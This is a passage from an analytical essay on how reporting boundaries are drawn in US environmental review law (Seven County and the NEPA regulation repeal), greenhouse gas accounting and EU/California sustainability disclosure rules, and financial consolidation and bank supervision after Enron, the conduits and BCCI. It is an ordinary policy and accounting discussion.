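Less than a year after *Finch*, the US Supreme Court ruled the other way in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed 88-mile railway that would connect the oil fields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The federal Surface Transportation Board had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found it inadequate because the Board had not fully analyzed the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

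In May 2025, all eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that NEPA requires an agency to study the project in front of it but lets it leave out the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones. The oil wells and refineries were separate in time and place, and the Board did not regulate them. An agency must still consider distant effects of the project itself, such as polluted runoff from a construction site that kills fish many miles downstream.

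Kavanaugh also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far an assessment should extend. A court should not automatically cancel an approval because the assessment has a gap, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently without it. The other three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railway over what people might do with the oil it carried.

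The two cases conflict only in part, because their facts differ. Surrey's council could refuse permission for an oil well, and everyone knew what would happen to the oil. The Board was considering a railway, which could carry other goods, and had little authority over oil production. But the courts disagree about how to treat a refinery that stands between the project and the harm. Lord Leggatt treated refining as a step towards an inevitable result, whereas Kavanaugh treated refineries as separate projects whose effects the Board could ignore. Under Kavanaugh's approach, an agency can exclude a harm that everyone expects if someone else's project stands between the harm and the project under review.

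### The repeal of the American regulations

The Council on Environmental Quality, an office that advises the president, issued the 1978 regulations. In 2020, the first Trump administration removed the requirement to consider cumulative effects, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Council to propose repealing the regulations. The repeal took effect on April 11, 2025, and the Council made it final in January 2026.

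NEPA itself remains in force. Since Congress amended it in 2023, its text has required agencies to study the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of a proposed action, and has set deadlines and page limits. But no government-wide rule now defines connected actions or cumulative effects. Each agency has its own procedures, and some, including the Departments of the Interior and Energy, have moved much of the detail from regulations into guidance, which is easier to change.

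The rule against segmentation survives in part. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), two years before the regulations existed, the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region. A lawyer could still rely on that case, but after *Seven County* a judge would be slower to overrule the agency. Some states also have their own laws, such as California's requirement that agencies assess cumulative impacts and New York's restrictions on segmentation. A project in either state may therefore face a stricter test under state law than under federal law.

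### Better decisions or longer delays

Critics of these rules have good evidence that environmental review is slow. The Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that federal agencies took an average of four and a half years to complete an impact statement. Lawsuits can add time. *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) found that 28 percent of the 355 major projects it studied faced litigation. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants faster construction of energy projects, examined NEPA cases in the appeals courts from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, but on average more than four years passed between the original approval and the end of the case. In the Utah railway case, the Supreme Court similarly ruled three and a half years after the Board had approved the project.

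Requiring agencies to study cumulative or indirect effects makes them especially easy to sue, because an opponent can always name one more effect the agency didn't study. Agencies protect themselves by writing thousands of pages. This could make assessments worse as well as slower, because few officials or neighbors will read 3,600 pages to find the important ones.

Defenders reply that lawsuits are rare. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, estimated that about one in 450 NEPA decisions ends up in court. This is compatible with the 28 percent figure, because most of those decisions concern minor matters such as trail repairs, while Bennon and Wilson looked only at large projects. The 28 percent figure is more relevant to someone who wants to build a power line. In a later study of about 41,000 Forest Service decisions, Ruple and two colleagues traced many delays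 to staff shortages, unstable budgets and slow replies from applicants, problems that repealing the rule on cumulative effects would not fix.

It is harder to show that assessments improve decisions, because nobody can observe what an agency would have approved without one. Ruple and Capone (2016) compared companies' original proposals for oil and gas projects in the western United States with the versions the government approved, and found that the approved versions generally did less environmental damage. This is encouraging, but a company that expects to bargain may ask for more wells than it wants, so the comparison may overstate the improvement.

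Even where the law required agencies and developers to assess cumulative effects, they may not have taken the duty seriously. Cooper and Sheate (2002) reviewed 50 British environmental statements and found that about half mentioned cumulative effects, but only nine discussed them. If that is typical, the duty may have done less good than its supporters hoped, but it can hardly have caused much of the delay in the other 41 cases.

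None of these studies separates the rules on segmentation, cumulative effects and indirect effects from the rest of environmental review. The American repeal may make that possible. If some agencies keep analyzing cumulative effects and others stop, researchers could compare how long the two groups' reviews take and how often those reviews change a project.

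## Reporting emissions and impacts outside the company

*Finch* settled whether the assessment of one oil well had to include the burning of its oil. Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions face a similar question about everything they buy and sell. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards first published in 2001 by the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. The Protocol gives companies some choice about where to draw their reporting boundary, but it also has names for the emissions they leave outside it.

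### Two boundaries

The organizational boundary determines which operations count as the company's own. Companies must use either the equity share approach or the control approach, according to the binding rules listed in Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2025). Under equity share, a company counts emissions in proportion to its ownership of each operation. Under the control approach, it counts all the emissions from operations it controls and none from the others, even those it partly owns, according to Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach*. The company can define control as either financial or operational, where operational control means the authority to decide how the operation runs.

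Suppose a company owns 40 percent of a data center that its partner operates and that emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The company counts 40,000 tonnes under the equity share approach and none under operational control. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls operational control the most common choice and says it usually fits best with "what an organization feels it is responsible for". This choice can let a company leave out emissions from sites it partly owns, but the company must use the same approach throughout the group, so it can't use one for its clean sites and another for its dirty ones.

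The operational boundary then sorts emissions into three "Scopes", which are categories of emissions and have nothing to do with audit scope:

- *Scope 1* covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and generators.
- *Scope 2* covers the production of electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys.
- *Scope 3* covers everything else in its value chain, from its suppliers to the use and disposal of its products.

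Scope 3 has 15 categories. Eight are upstream, including purchased goods and services, business travel and commuting, and seven are downstream, including customers' use of the company's products. The last category, investments, covers the 40 percent stake. *Organisational boundaries* reproduces an example from the Protocol's Scope 3 standard in which the emissions of a business that a company partly owns but doesn't operate move from Scope 1 to Scope 3. A company that reports Scope 3 therefore still counts these emissions, whichever approach it chooses. But the Protocol's basic standard, from 2004, requires only Scopes 1 and 2.

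### Outsourcing a data center

Suppose the invented company Brindle sells its data center to a cloud company and rents computing from the buyer. The same servers do the same work on the same electricity. In tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, Brindle's emissions change as follows:

| | Brindle runs the data center | Brindle rents computing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Scope 2 | 42,000 | 2,000 |
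| Scope 3 | 12,000 | 57,000 |
| Total | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The data center's gas generators emit 5,000 tonnes, and power stations emit 40,000 tonnes to supply its electricity. After the sale, Brindle counts all 45,000 tonnes in Scope 3 because they now come from a service it buys. If it publishes only Scopes 1 and 2, its reported emissions fall by 94 percent, from 48,000 tonnes to 3,000, although the same amount still enters the atmosphere.

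The Protocol partly prevents this by requiring a company that outsources a significant activity to recalculate the emissions for its baseline year, so Brindle could not advertise a 94 percent cut. Its current figure would still look small next to that of a competitor with its own data center. If Brindle instead sold only the building and went on running the equipment, it would keep operational control, and the emissions would stay in Scopes 1 and 2.

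### Why an optional category was still useful

A reader can't tell from Brindle's AI certificate that the company also makes an image generator. Omissions are easier to spot in an emissions report, because the Protocol has published the list of 15 categories. If a company reports only travel and commuting, anyone can see that 13 categories are missing and ask why. Researchers can also estimate the missing emissions.

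In *Harmonizing Corporate Carbon Footprints*, Klaaßen and Stoll (2021) estimated the Scope 3 emissions of 56 technology companies by a standardized method and compared the results with what the companies had published. The corporate reports left out about half of total emissions, or 391 million tonnes a year, of which 202 million were upstream and 189 million downstream. The standardized footprint was 99 percent larger than the reported one for software and service companies and 110 percent larger for hardware companies.

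The median company's emissions figure quadrupled, so a typical company had reported only about a quarter of its footprint. The total for all 56 companies only doubled, so those with the largest reported emissions had left out a smaller share. The Technical University of Munich (2021), where both researchers worked, also reports that many companies gave different emissions figures in different places.

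When a cloud company runs a chipmaker's processors, the emissions belong in both the chipmaker's Scope 3 and the cloud company's Scope 2, so an industry-wide total such as the 391 million tonnes counts some of them twice and does not measure previously unknown pollution. The missing amounts are also estimates, so the study is much better evidence of how incomplete the individual reports were than of how much the industry emits.

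Stoll concluded that voluntary guidelines alone were unlikely to produce accurate reports, and called for binding ones. In 2026, Sustainability Online's *Why corporate definitions of Scope 3 emissions differ* was still warning investors that two companies in the same sector, with similar operations, can report different Scope 3 totals.

### Double counting, poor data and lack of control

Critics of Scope 3 are right that it counts the same emissions more than once, and it does so by design. After Brindle's sale, the cloud company reports the 45,000 tonnes in its own Scopes 1 and 2, and Brindle reports them in Scope 3. The double counting is harmless if the aim is to find everyone who could reduce the emissions, since the cloud company can buy cleaner power and Brindle can use less computing. But adding up Scope 3 across companies to get a national total is a serious mistake. A national total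 should include only Scope 1.

Even Scope 1 emissions can add up to the wrong total when companies choose different organizational boundaries. Suppose the jointly owned data center emits its 100,000 tonnes from its own gas turbines. If the 40 percent owner uses equity share and the operator uses operational control, they report 140,000 tonnes between them. To add up many companies' contributions, as in the case of the overloaded power grid, a regulator would need to require them all to use the same rule.

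The second objection is that the data are poor. A company rarely knows what its suppliers' suppliers emit, so it often multiplies what it spends by an industry average. Rough figures are good enough for some purposes. If Brindle's Scope 3 figure of 57,000 tonnes were twice the true one, Scope 3 would still be more than nine times as large as the other two Scopes together, and Brindle would still know to start there. But rough figures are a poor basis for rewarding improvement. An estimate based on spending doesn't change if Brindle moves to a cleaner cloud company that charges the same price, and it goes down if Brindle moves to a cheaper and dirtier one.

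Finally, companies object that they are being held responsible for things other people do. Part of the reply is that, as with employers who lease hiring software, a company can measure and report its contribution to a harm even when it can't fix the harm alone. Brindle also chose its cloud supplier. This reply works less well downstream, for companies like the steelmaker in Lord Leggatt's example. Campaigners may also use a published number to blame a company for emissions it had little power to prevent.

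### Which harms a report must mention

A wide boundary is of limited use if the company can then decide that most of what it finds there is unimportant. Accountants call information "material" if leaving it out could influence a reader's decisions, so what counts as material depends on who the reader is.

Under financial materiality, a company reports for investors and lenders, and it includes a social or environmental issue if the issue could affect its profits, cash flow or access to money. Under double materiality, it also reports its significant effects on people and the environment. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the European Union's general standard for sustainability reports, states that an impact can be material whether or not it matters financially. EFRAG is the association that advises the European Commission on these standards.

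Suppose a large company's data center takes water from an aquifer that a small town also uses, and each of the following effects is big enough to count:

| Effect | Financial materiality | Double materiality |
|---|---|---|
| A drought could force the data center to close for a month | In the report | In the report |
| Farmers whose wells have run dry are suing for a large sum | In the report | In the report |
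| Households' wells have run dry, and they have no legal claim | Left out | In the report |

In terms of the earlier inequality, a company using financial materiality decides whether to report a harm based on *rH*, the part that comes back to it. Under double materiality, it also considers *H*, the harm itself. The households' loss may be the worst of the three effects, but its *r* is close to zero. Investors might still hear about it if the town became angry enough to threaten the data center's permit.

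Under the European standard, the severity of a harm depends on how serious it is, how widespread, and how hard to undo, and any one of these can make it severe. For possible future harms, the company also considers likelihood, but if human rights are at stake, severity takes precedence. The company can't offset bad effects with good ones, so the jobs at the data center don't cancel out the dry wells. It also can't take credit for a protective measure it has only planned.

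The standard starts from the same group of companies as the financial accounts, which include every business the parent controls. Accountants may leave a subsidiary out of the accounts because it is financially trivial, but the sustainability report must cover it if its impacts are large enough. The company must also report on material impacts in its value chain, beyond its own operations. EFRAG's examples include a manufacturer whose products contain cobalt mined by children several suppliers away, and a bank whose borrower pollutes land and water.

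If the standards have no topic for a material harm, the company must add its own disclosure. A large company with an image generator like Brindle's therefore could not leave fake nudes out of its report just because no European standard has a heading for them.

The company could still try to argue that the harm was too small to report. It performs the assessment itself, and it does not have to search exhaustively or examine every possible impact. It may also decide from a general look at its business that a whole topic is immaterial, as long as this is evident. These limits spare companies from reporting on topics irrelevant to their business, but they also give a company some room to overlook a harm that a more thorough search would have found.

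The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), whose standards many companies use voluntarily, published a briefing in December 2026 on why reporting needs to cover both financial materiality and a company's impacts, according to Sustainability Online's *GRI calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026). GRI's standards are about impacts, so it would lose influence if the world settled on financial materiality alone.

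### The EU directive after the cuts

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive made double materiality a legal duty in the EU. Before lawmakers narrowed its scope, the directive covered listed companies and any large company that met at least two of three criteria: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees, as Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains. Since the amending directive of February 2026, an EU company is covered only if it has both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. An EU software company with 900 employees and €2 billion in sales is now exempt, regardless of how much water its data centers use. Companies from outside the EU are covered if they have more than €450 million in turnover in the EU.

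The European Commission also cut more than 60 percent of the standards' mandatory datapoints, the separate items a company has to report, according to its *Commission adopts revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026). The revised standards came into force on November 10, 2026, and apply to financial years from January 2027, according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*.

The changes left double materiality in place, which E3G (2026), a climate think tank, welcomed. In its comments on the draft, E3G also warned that some of the changes could make the reports less reliable and harder to compare. One change in the final text lets companies choose between financial and operational control when they draw the boundary for their emissions. The Commission wanted to match international standards, but as the example of the jointly owned data center shows, two companies in the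 same position could report very different Scope 1 figures.

One aim of the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), according to its memorandum, is to reduce the risk that auditors push companies to report unnecessary information. Unlike most of the auditors discussed so far, who settled for too little, these may have demanded too much, perhaps because an auditor is more likely to get into trouble over a missing item than over a superfluous one. Under the new standards, companies "shall not" report immaterial information, with a few exceptions, where EFRAG had proposed only that they need not. This should make the reports shorter, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to leave out a harm when it isn't sure the harm is material.

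### California's law and the international standards

California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions. The first reports, on Scopes 1 and 2, were due on November 10, 2026, and Scope 3 was to follow in 2027. The day before the deadline, a divided federal appeals court ruled that the Scope 3 requirement probably violates the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to compel speech.

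The court treated Scopes 1 and 2 as factual information about a company's own operations, which a state can require fairly easily. It applied a much stricter test to Scope 3, which it described as concerning "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that California failed this test because companies would have to collect data from their suppliers or rely on averages, and the court thought neither was accurate enough. The court suggested that the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates.

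The court accepted studies finding that mandatory reporting of Scopes 1 and 2 had reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, but California had submitted no comparable evidence for Scope 3. Few companies have had to report Scope 3 for long, so researchers have had little to study.

The court also ruled against all of SB 261, a companion law about the financial risks that climate change poses to companies themselves, so its objections went beyond wide reporting boundaries. In the court's view, SB 261 made companies give opinions about an uncertain future on a politically contested subject. Neither ruling is final. A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3, and if it can't, California will probably lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports as well.

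The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which belongs to the same foundation as the board that writes international accounting standards, published its first two standards in June 2023. Both use financial materiality, but the climate standard still requires companies to report Scope 3 emissions, because a carbon tax on a company's suppliers or a change in its customers' habits can reduce its profits. The American court, by contrast, thought the link between Scope 3 and investment decisions was too weak. The ISSB cannot force anyone to use its standards, so their effect depends on national regulators. In December 2025, it allowed banks and insurers to leave out some emissions connected with their financial business, such as those linked to derivatives.

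Under the ISSB's approach, a company reports its suppliers' emissions because they may cost it money. The reporting boundary can therefore extend far along the value chain and still leave out the households next to the data center whose wells have run dry.

### The revision of the Protocol

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is under revision. According to a November 2025 presentation (GHG Protocol, 2025), its working group has considered whether to keep all three methods of setting the organizational boundary, drop some of them, or require a single one. A single method would remove a choice that companies can now make in their own favor. A progress update, *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), also lists the operational boundary among the first topics for revision.

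The Scope 2 rules matter most for AI companies, because data centers use a lot of electricity. A company can currently buy certificates from a solar farm and report low emissions for the power its data center uses at midnight. The proposed revision would require certificates to match the company's electricity use hour by hour and to come from sources that could plausibly supply its grid. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reports resistance to the changes, a second consultation planned for late 2026, and a new standard expected in 2027.

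Another dispute concerns who writes the rules. A scientist resigned from the World Resources Institute over how the Protocol should count forest carbon, according to Accounting Today's *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026). *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?* (Aronoff, 2026) describes a second resignation, accusations of industry capture and allegedly secret working groups. Whoever is right, companies that can no longer choose their own boundaries have a strong reason to influence the people who set them.

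### Who pays for a wide boundary

The costs of wide reporting are easy to find. EFRAG estimated that its proposed cuts to the European standards would save companies about €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or €4.7 billion including other businesses in their value chains. Those other businesses would account for about €1 billion of the total savings, more than a fifth.

These businesses bear a burden because a large company can't report on its suppliers without asking them questions. A small firm that sells parts to ten large customers may get ten different questionnaires. The law doesn't require it to answer them, but ignoring them would be unwise. The EU now bars large companies from requiring businesses with fewer than 1,000 employees to provide more information than a voluntary standard contains. This is easier on small suppliers, and the shared format should make their answers easier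 to compare. But a manufacturer whose cobalt came from a small trader may learn less about the mine.

The benefits are much harder to count. Nobody has a good estimate, for example, of what it is worth to a town to read about its aquifer in a company's report. EFRAG assessed the benefits mostly in words, so anyone comparing them with the costs had to weigh a description against billions of euros. EFRAG's figures also cover its own draft, not the Commission's final version, and include savings on every topic, so they don't show the separate cost of Scope 3 or double materiality.

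Companies that must report are also better organized than the people affected by what they report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that sued, and its *U.S. Chamber Welcomes Decision to Pause California Climate Disclosure Law* (2025) objects to "massive compliance costs for companies and their supply chains". Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies, reaffirmed its support for the California laws after the ruling. But the people most affected by a company's emissions or water use mostly don't know that these reports exist. A politician who cuts reporting duties can therefore expect thanks from companies, which notice the savings at once, and few complaints from households, because they don't know what the reports could have told them.

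## Financial rules on hidden entities and system-wide risk

European sustainability reports take their boundary from the financial accounts, which have had gaps of their own. In the 1990s, an American company could keep a business it had set up out of its accounts if an outside investor put in as little as 3 percent of the money. Accountants tightened that rule after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Regulators likewise adopted most financial rules on scope after a company had escaped the existing ones.

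### Enron's partnerships

Consolidated accounts combine the assets, debts and profits of a parent and the businesses it controls, as if they were one company. A special-purpose entity is a company or partnership set up for a narrow task, such as holding one group of investments. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), an inquiry for Enron's board, describes two conditions for leaving such an entity out of the consolidated accounts. An independent owner had to control the entity, and that owner had to invest an amount equal to at least 3 percent of the entity's assets and keep the money at risk throughout.

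In 1993, Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron kept JEDI's debt off its own balance sheet. When Enron bought out CalPERS in 1997, it needed a new independent partner, or the debt would appear. It used Chewco, a partnership run by an Enron employee, Michael Kopper. Chewco raised about $383 million:

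- $240 million from a bank loan that Enron guaranteed
- $132 million from JEDI itself
- $11.5 million that the parties described as equity, or about 3 percent of the total

Enron had found no outside investor. Kopper put in $125,000, and Barclays Bank lent almost all the rest of the "equity". The documents called the interest "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as an investment. Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI paid. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3 percent.

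Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, looked at Chewco again in the fall of 2001 and concluded that both partnerships had belonged in the accounts since 1997. Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the corrected figures in millions of dollars:

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, first reported | 6,254 | 7,357 | 8,152 | 10,229 |
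| Debt, restated | 6,965 | 7,918 | 8,837 | 10,857 |
| Net income, first reported | 105 | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Net income, restated | 9 | 590 | 643 | 847 |

The restatement removed $586 million of net income, or about 20 percent, including the first three quarters of 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*. Hidden entities accounted for only part of this. Another $51 million, for 1997, came from corrections that had been proposed in the original audit but set aside as immaterial. That was almost half of the year's reported net income, but only a tenth of the larger "recurring" figure that Enron preferred to show investors.

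JEDI and Chewco added between 6 and 11 percent to Enron's reported debt, which is not enough to explain a bankruptcy. Powers and colleagues found a bigger problem in a group of later entities that supposedly insured Enron against losses on its investments. They would have paid Enron mostly with its own stock, so Enron had insured itself. These deals inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion in a little over a year.

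Enron broke the 3 percent rule, but the rule was also weak. With another $6.6 million of real outside money and a clearly independent owner, Enron could have lawfully kept $711 million of debt out of its 1997 accounts.

Enron also timed transactions around the end of reporting periods. Near the end of two quarters in 1999, it sold interests in seven assets to partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and it bought back five of them after the reporting period had closed. Some of the repurchases may have had innocent explanations. In three cases, though, the investigators found some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect the buyer from losses, which would make it hard to call those transactions sales.

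Andersen approved most of this. It billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and Fastow deals, on top of its audit fees, so it was auditing structures it had helped to design.

### Control tests after Enron

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, issued a new test for consolidation in January 2003 and revised it in December as FIN 46(R). It applied to "variable interest entities", roughly those with too little equity to finance themselves or whose shareholders lack the usual rights. As the Journal of Accountancy explains, a company had to consolidate such an entity if it absorbed the majority of the expected losses or received the majority of the expected returns. The test had some effect at once, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Supplementary Information Regarding Balance Sheet Data for December 17, 2003* records that banks had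 brought entities they sponsored onto their balance sheets.

But sometimes nobody has a majority of either, so nobody consolidates the entity, as a lawyer points out in projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*. A bank could arrange this, or find someone else to hold the majority.

In June 2009, FASB replaced the arithmetic with a judgment about control in FAS 167. FASB's *Briefing Document* explains that the old calculation no longer determines by itself whether a company must consolidate an entity. In FASB's wording, a company must consolidate if it has "the power to direct the activities that most significantly impact" the entity's economic performance, and also has losses or benefits from it that could be significant. IFRS 10, the international standard from 2011, similarly requires power over the entity, exposure to variable returns, and the ability to use the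 power to affect those returns.

Suppose a bank sets up a vehicle that holds $1 billion of mortgages. The bank chooses the mortgages and deals with borrowers who fall behind. In nine years out of ten, the vehicle loses $5 million, and in the tenth it loses $55 million, so the average loss is $10 million a year. For a fee, an outside investor agrees to take the first $6 million of any year's losses, and the bank covers the rest.

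The investor's average loss is 0.9 × $5 million + 0.1 × $6 million, or $5.1 million. The bank's is 0.1 × $49 million, or $4.9 million. The official formula for expected losses was more complicated but allowed the same kind of split.

| Test | Who meets it | Does the bank consolidate? |
|---|---|---|
| FIN 46(R): majority of expected losses | The investor, with 51 percent | No |
| FAS 167: power, plus potentially significant losses or benefits | The bank | Yes |
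| IFRS 10: power, variable returns, and a link between them | The bank | Yes |

Under FIN 46(R), the bank does not consolidate a vehicle that could cost it $49 million in a bad year and the investor only $6 million. The newer tests would require the bank to consolidate it. But if an independent manager chose the mortgages and the bank couldn't dismiss that manager, the bank would probably not consolidate, because it would lack power over the vehicle even though its exposure would still be $49 million.

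A control test can also include too much. An asset manager directs its clients' funds and may earn large fees from them, so the 2009 test would have put many of these funds on managers' balance sheets. PwC writes that most people who prepare or use accounts thought this would not be useful. FASB let those managers keep using the older approach while it developed a better rule, which it published in 2015. FASB decided who could use the older test, whereas the Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets every company choose between tests of control.

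### How bank vehicles stayed outside until 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks sponsored entities called conduits, which bought mortgages and other loans with money borrowed for a few weeks at a time. In *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) found that commercial banks had used conduits to hold $1.3 trillion of assets while keeping most of the risk through guarantees. When lenders panicked in 2007, the banks bore nearly all the losses.

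FIN 46(R) had been in force for more than three years by then. Bens and Monahan (2008), in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, found that American banks cut back their conduits after the rule was introduced, but that some paid to restructure them to avoid consolidation. They usually did this by selling a thin slice of first losses to an outsider, as in the example.

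Two exemptions also helped. In 2004, American regulators let banks leave a conduit's assets out when calculating how much capital they needed, even if they consolidated the conduit in their accounts. A "qualifying special-purpose entity", a supposedly passive vehicle used for many packages of mortgages, did not have to be consolidated at all until FASB abolished the category in 2009, as the Journal of Accountancy reported.

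In December 2007, Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from a group of its investment vehicles onto its balance sheet, although it had not been obliged to rescue them. It presumably feared for its reputation if it let their investors lose money. A test based on contracts would have missed part of this risk, because such tests cannot easily detect unwritten promises.

### When management restricts the evidence

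A consolidation rule does little good if managers can stop the auditor from examining the entities it adds to the company's accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after large frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, to regulate the auditors of listed companies. PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers scope limitations, which are restrictions that keep auditors from doing the work they consider necessary.

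Suppose a manufacturer won't let its auditor into a warehouse that holds a third of its stock. If the auditor can't establish what is there in some other way, they aren't allowed to give a clean opinion. If the problem is limited, they can give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the missing evidence. When the client imposes a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim, which means giving no opinion on the accounts.

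The standard also requires auditors to describe the gap in their own report and forbids them to leave the explanation to a note written by the client. They must use the word "except" or "exception", because the PCAOB considers phrases such as "subject to" too weak.

This doesn't stop a company from buying a narrower audit. *AS 3105* explicitly lets an auditor report on the balance sheet alone, with no statement of income or cash flows. That isn't a scope limitation, provided that the auditor can see everything relevant to the balance sheet.

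Under American securities law, a listed company must file a full set of audited consolidated statements every year, and the SEC's staff do not accept an audit report that is qualified because of its scope. PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires an ordinary clean opinion to cover the statements "taken as a whole". A company that changes auditors must announce it within days and disclose recent disagreements about accounting or "auditing scope or procedure", which makes it riskier to dismiss an auditor for asking to inspect a warehouse.

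Losing an auditor can be very expensive. In October 2024, EY resigned partway through its audit of the server maker Super Micro Computer, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. The shares fell by about a third in a day, and the company was nearly delisted from Nasdaq before a new auditor signed its accounts the following February. A special committee of the board found no evidence of fraud, so investors had reacted to the missing audit opinion rather than to a proven misstatement.

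These rules ensure a broad audit of the accounts, but the accounts can leave out harm to people who can't sue, as can reports based on financial materiality.

### A bank that no supervisor saw whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) operated in about 70 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and much of its management was in London. Different firms audited the two main banks until 1987. Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown (1992) concluded in *The BCCI Affair* that BCCI's founder had deliberately split up its structure, records and audits to escape control.

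In a simplified example, the Luxembourg bank has made a $100 million loan that nobody will repay. Shortly before its auditor arrives, the Cayman bank buys the loan at full price. The auditor in Luxembourg finds $100 million in cash, and the auditor in the Cayman Islands finds a recent loan with tidy paperwork. Someone who compared both banks' books on the same date and traced the loan between them would be much more likely to notice that the group had lost $100 million.

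Luxembourg's supervisor was nominally responsible for the bank, but almost all of the bank's business was elsewhere. From 1987, a single firm audited the group, and supervisors from several countries began meeting to discuss it. They did not close the bank until July 1991, after its auditor had reported fraud on a huge scale. Combining information from across the group was therefore necessary, but it didn't lead to quick action.

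A year later, the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the largest economies, agreed on four rules. The Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) refers only to "recent developments", but BCCI was the main one:

1. A capable home supervisor oversees the whole group, checks its worldwide figures, and can forbid structures that get in the way.
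2. A bank needs consent from both its home supervisor and the host country's before it opens an office abroad.
3. Home supervisors can collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host country's supervisor finds that any of this is missing, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The fourth rule helps enforce the others, because a bank from a badly supervised country may lose access to London or New York. The standards also make it harder for supervisors to claim ignorance. A supervisor that thinks the usual division of work doesn't suit a particular bank must start talks with its counterpart. If it says nothing, it is treated as having accepted its share of the responsibility.

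Alford (1992), in *Basle Committee minimum standards*, thought the standards would not significantly improve regulation and still contained gaps that banks could use. Supervisors soon met obstacles to cross-border supervision, and by 1996 a working group that included offshore financial centers had drawn up 29 recommendations to address them (Basel Committee, 1996). The Committee also cannot make law. Congress had already passed a law in 1991 requiring similar supervision of foreign banks entering the United States, and GAO's *International Banking*, a report by Congress's audit office, examined whether other countries could use that law as a model. Later Basel rules have replaced the 1992 standards.

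### Why sound banks can fail together

Consolidated supervision protects against a hidden hole in one group. It is much less help when many healthy groups make the same bet.

Suppose ten banks each have $5 billion of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders are hurt. Each holds $40 billion of the same mortgage bonds. A supervisor asks every bank whether it could survive a 10 percent fall in the bonds' price. Each would lose $4 billion and have $1 billion of capital left, so all ten pass.

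The price then falls by 10 percent, and all ten banks try to sell bonds to repair their finances. There are few buyers, so the price drops by another 5 percent of its original level before any bank can sell. Each bank loses a further $2 billion, and all ten become insolvent. Every test was accurate, but each assumed that the other nine banks would do nothing. The danger came from the banks' shared holdings, as it did from the shared hiring model in the employers' case.

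### Scoring the largest banks

Since 2011, the Basel Committee has scored large banks by how much damage their failure would do to everyone else. The score has five categories with equal weight. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks. The right-hand column gives the shares of an invented bank:

| Category | What it measures | The bank's share |
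|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including some off the balance sheet | 3 percent |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to, borrowing from and securities linking it to other financial firms | 2 percent |
| Substitutability | Services that others would struggle to replace, such as payments and safekeeping | 4 percent |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded privately, and assets that are hard to value | 1 percent |
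| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts in other countries | 2.5 percent |

The average is 2.5 percent, or 250 points on the Committee's scale of 10,000. A bank with 130 points or more counts as globally important. One with 230 to 329 points must hold extra capital equal to 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count more.

The bank can't choose its categories, and arguing that it is unlikely to fail doesn't help, because the score measures only the consequences of failure. Regulators estimate *H*, the harm to others in the earlier inequality, and make the bank pay in advance for some protection against it.

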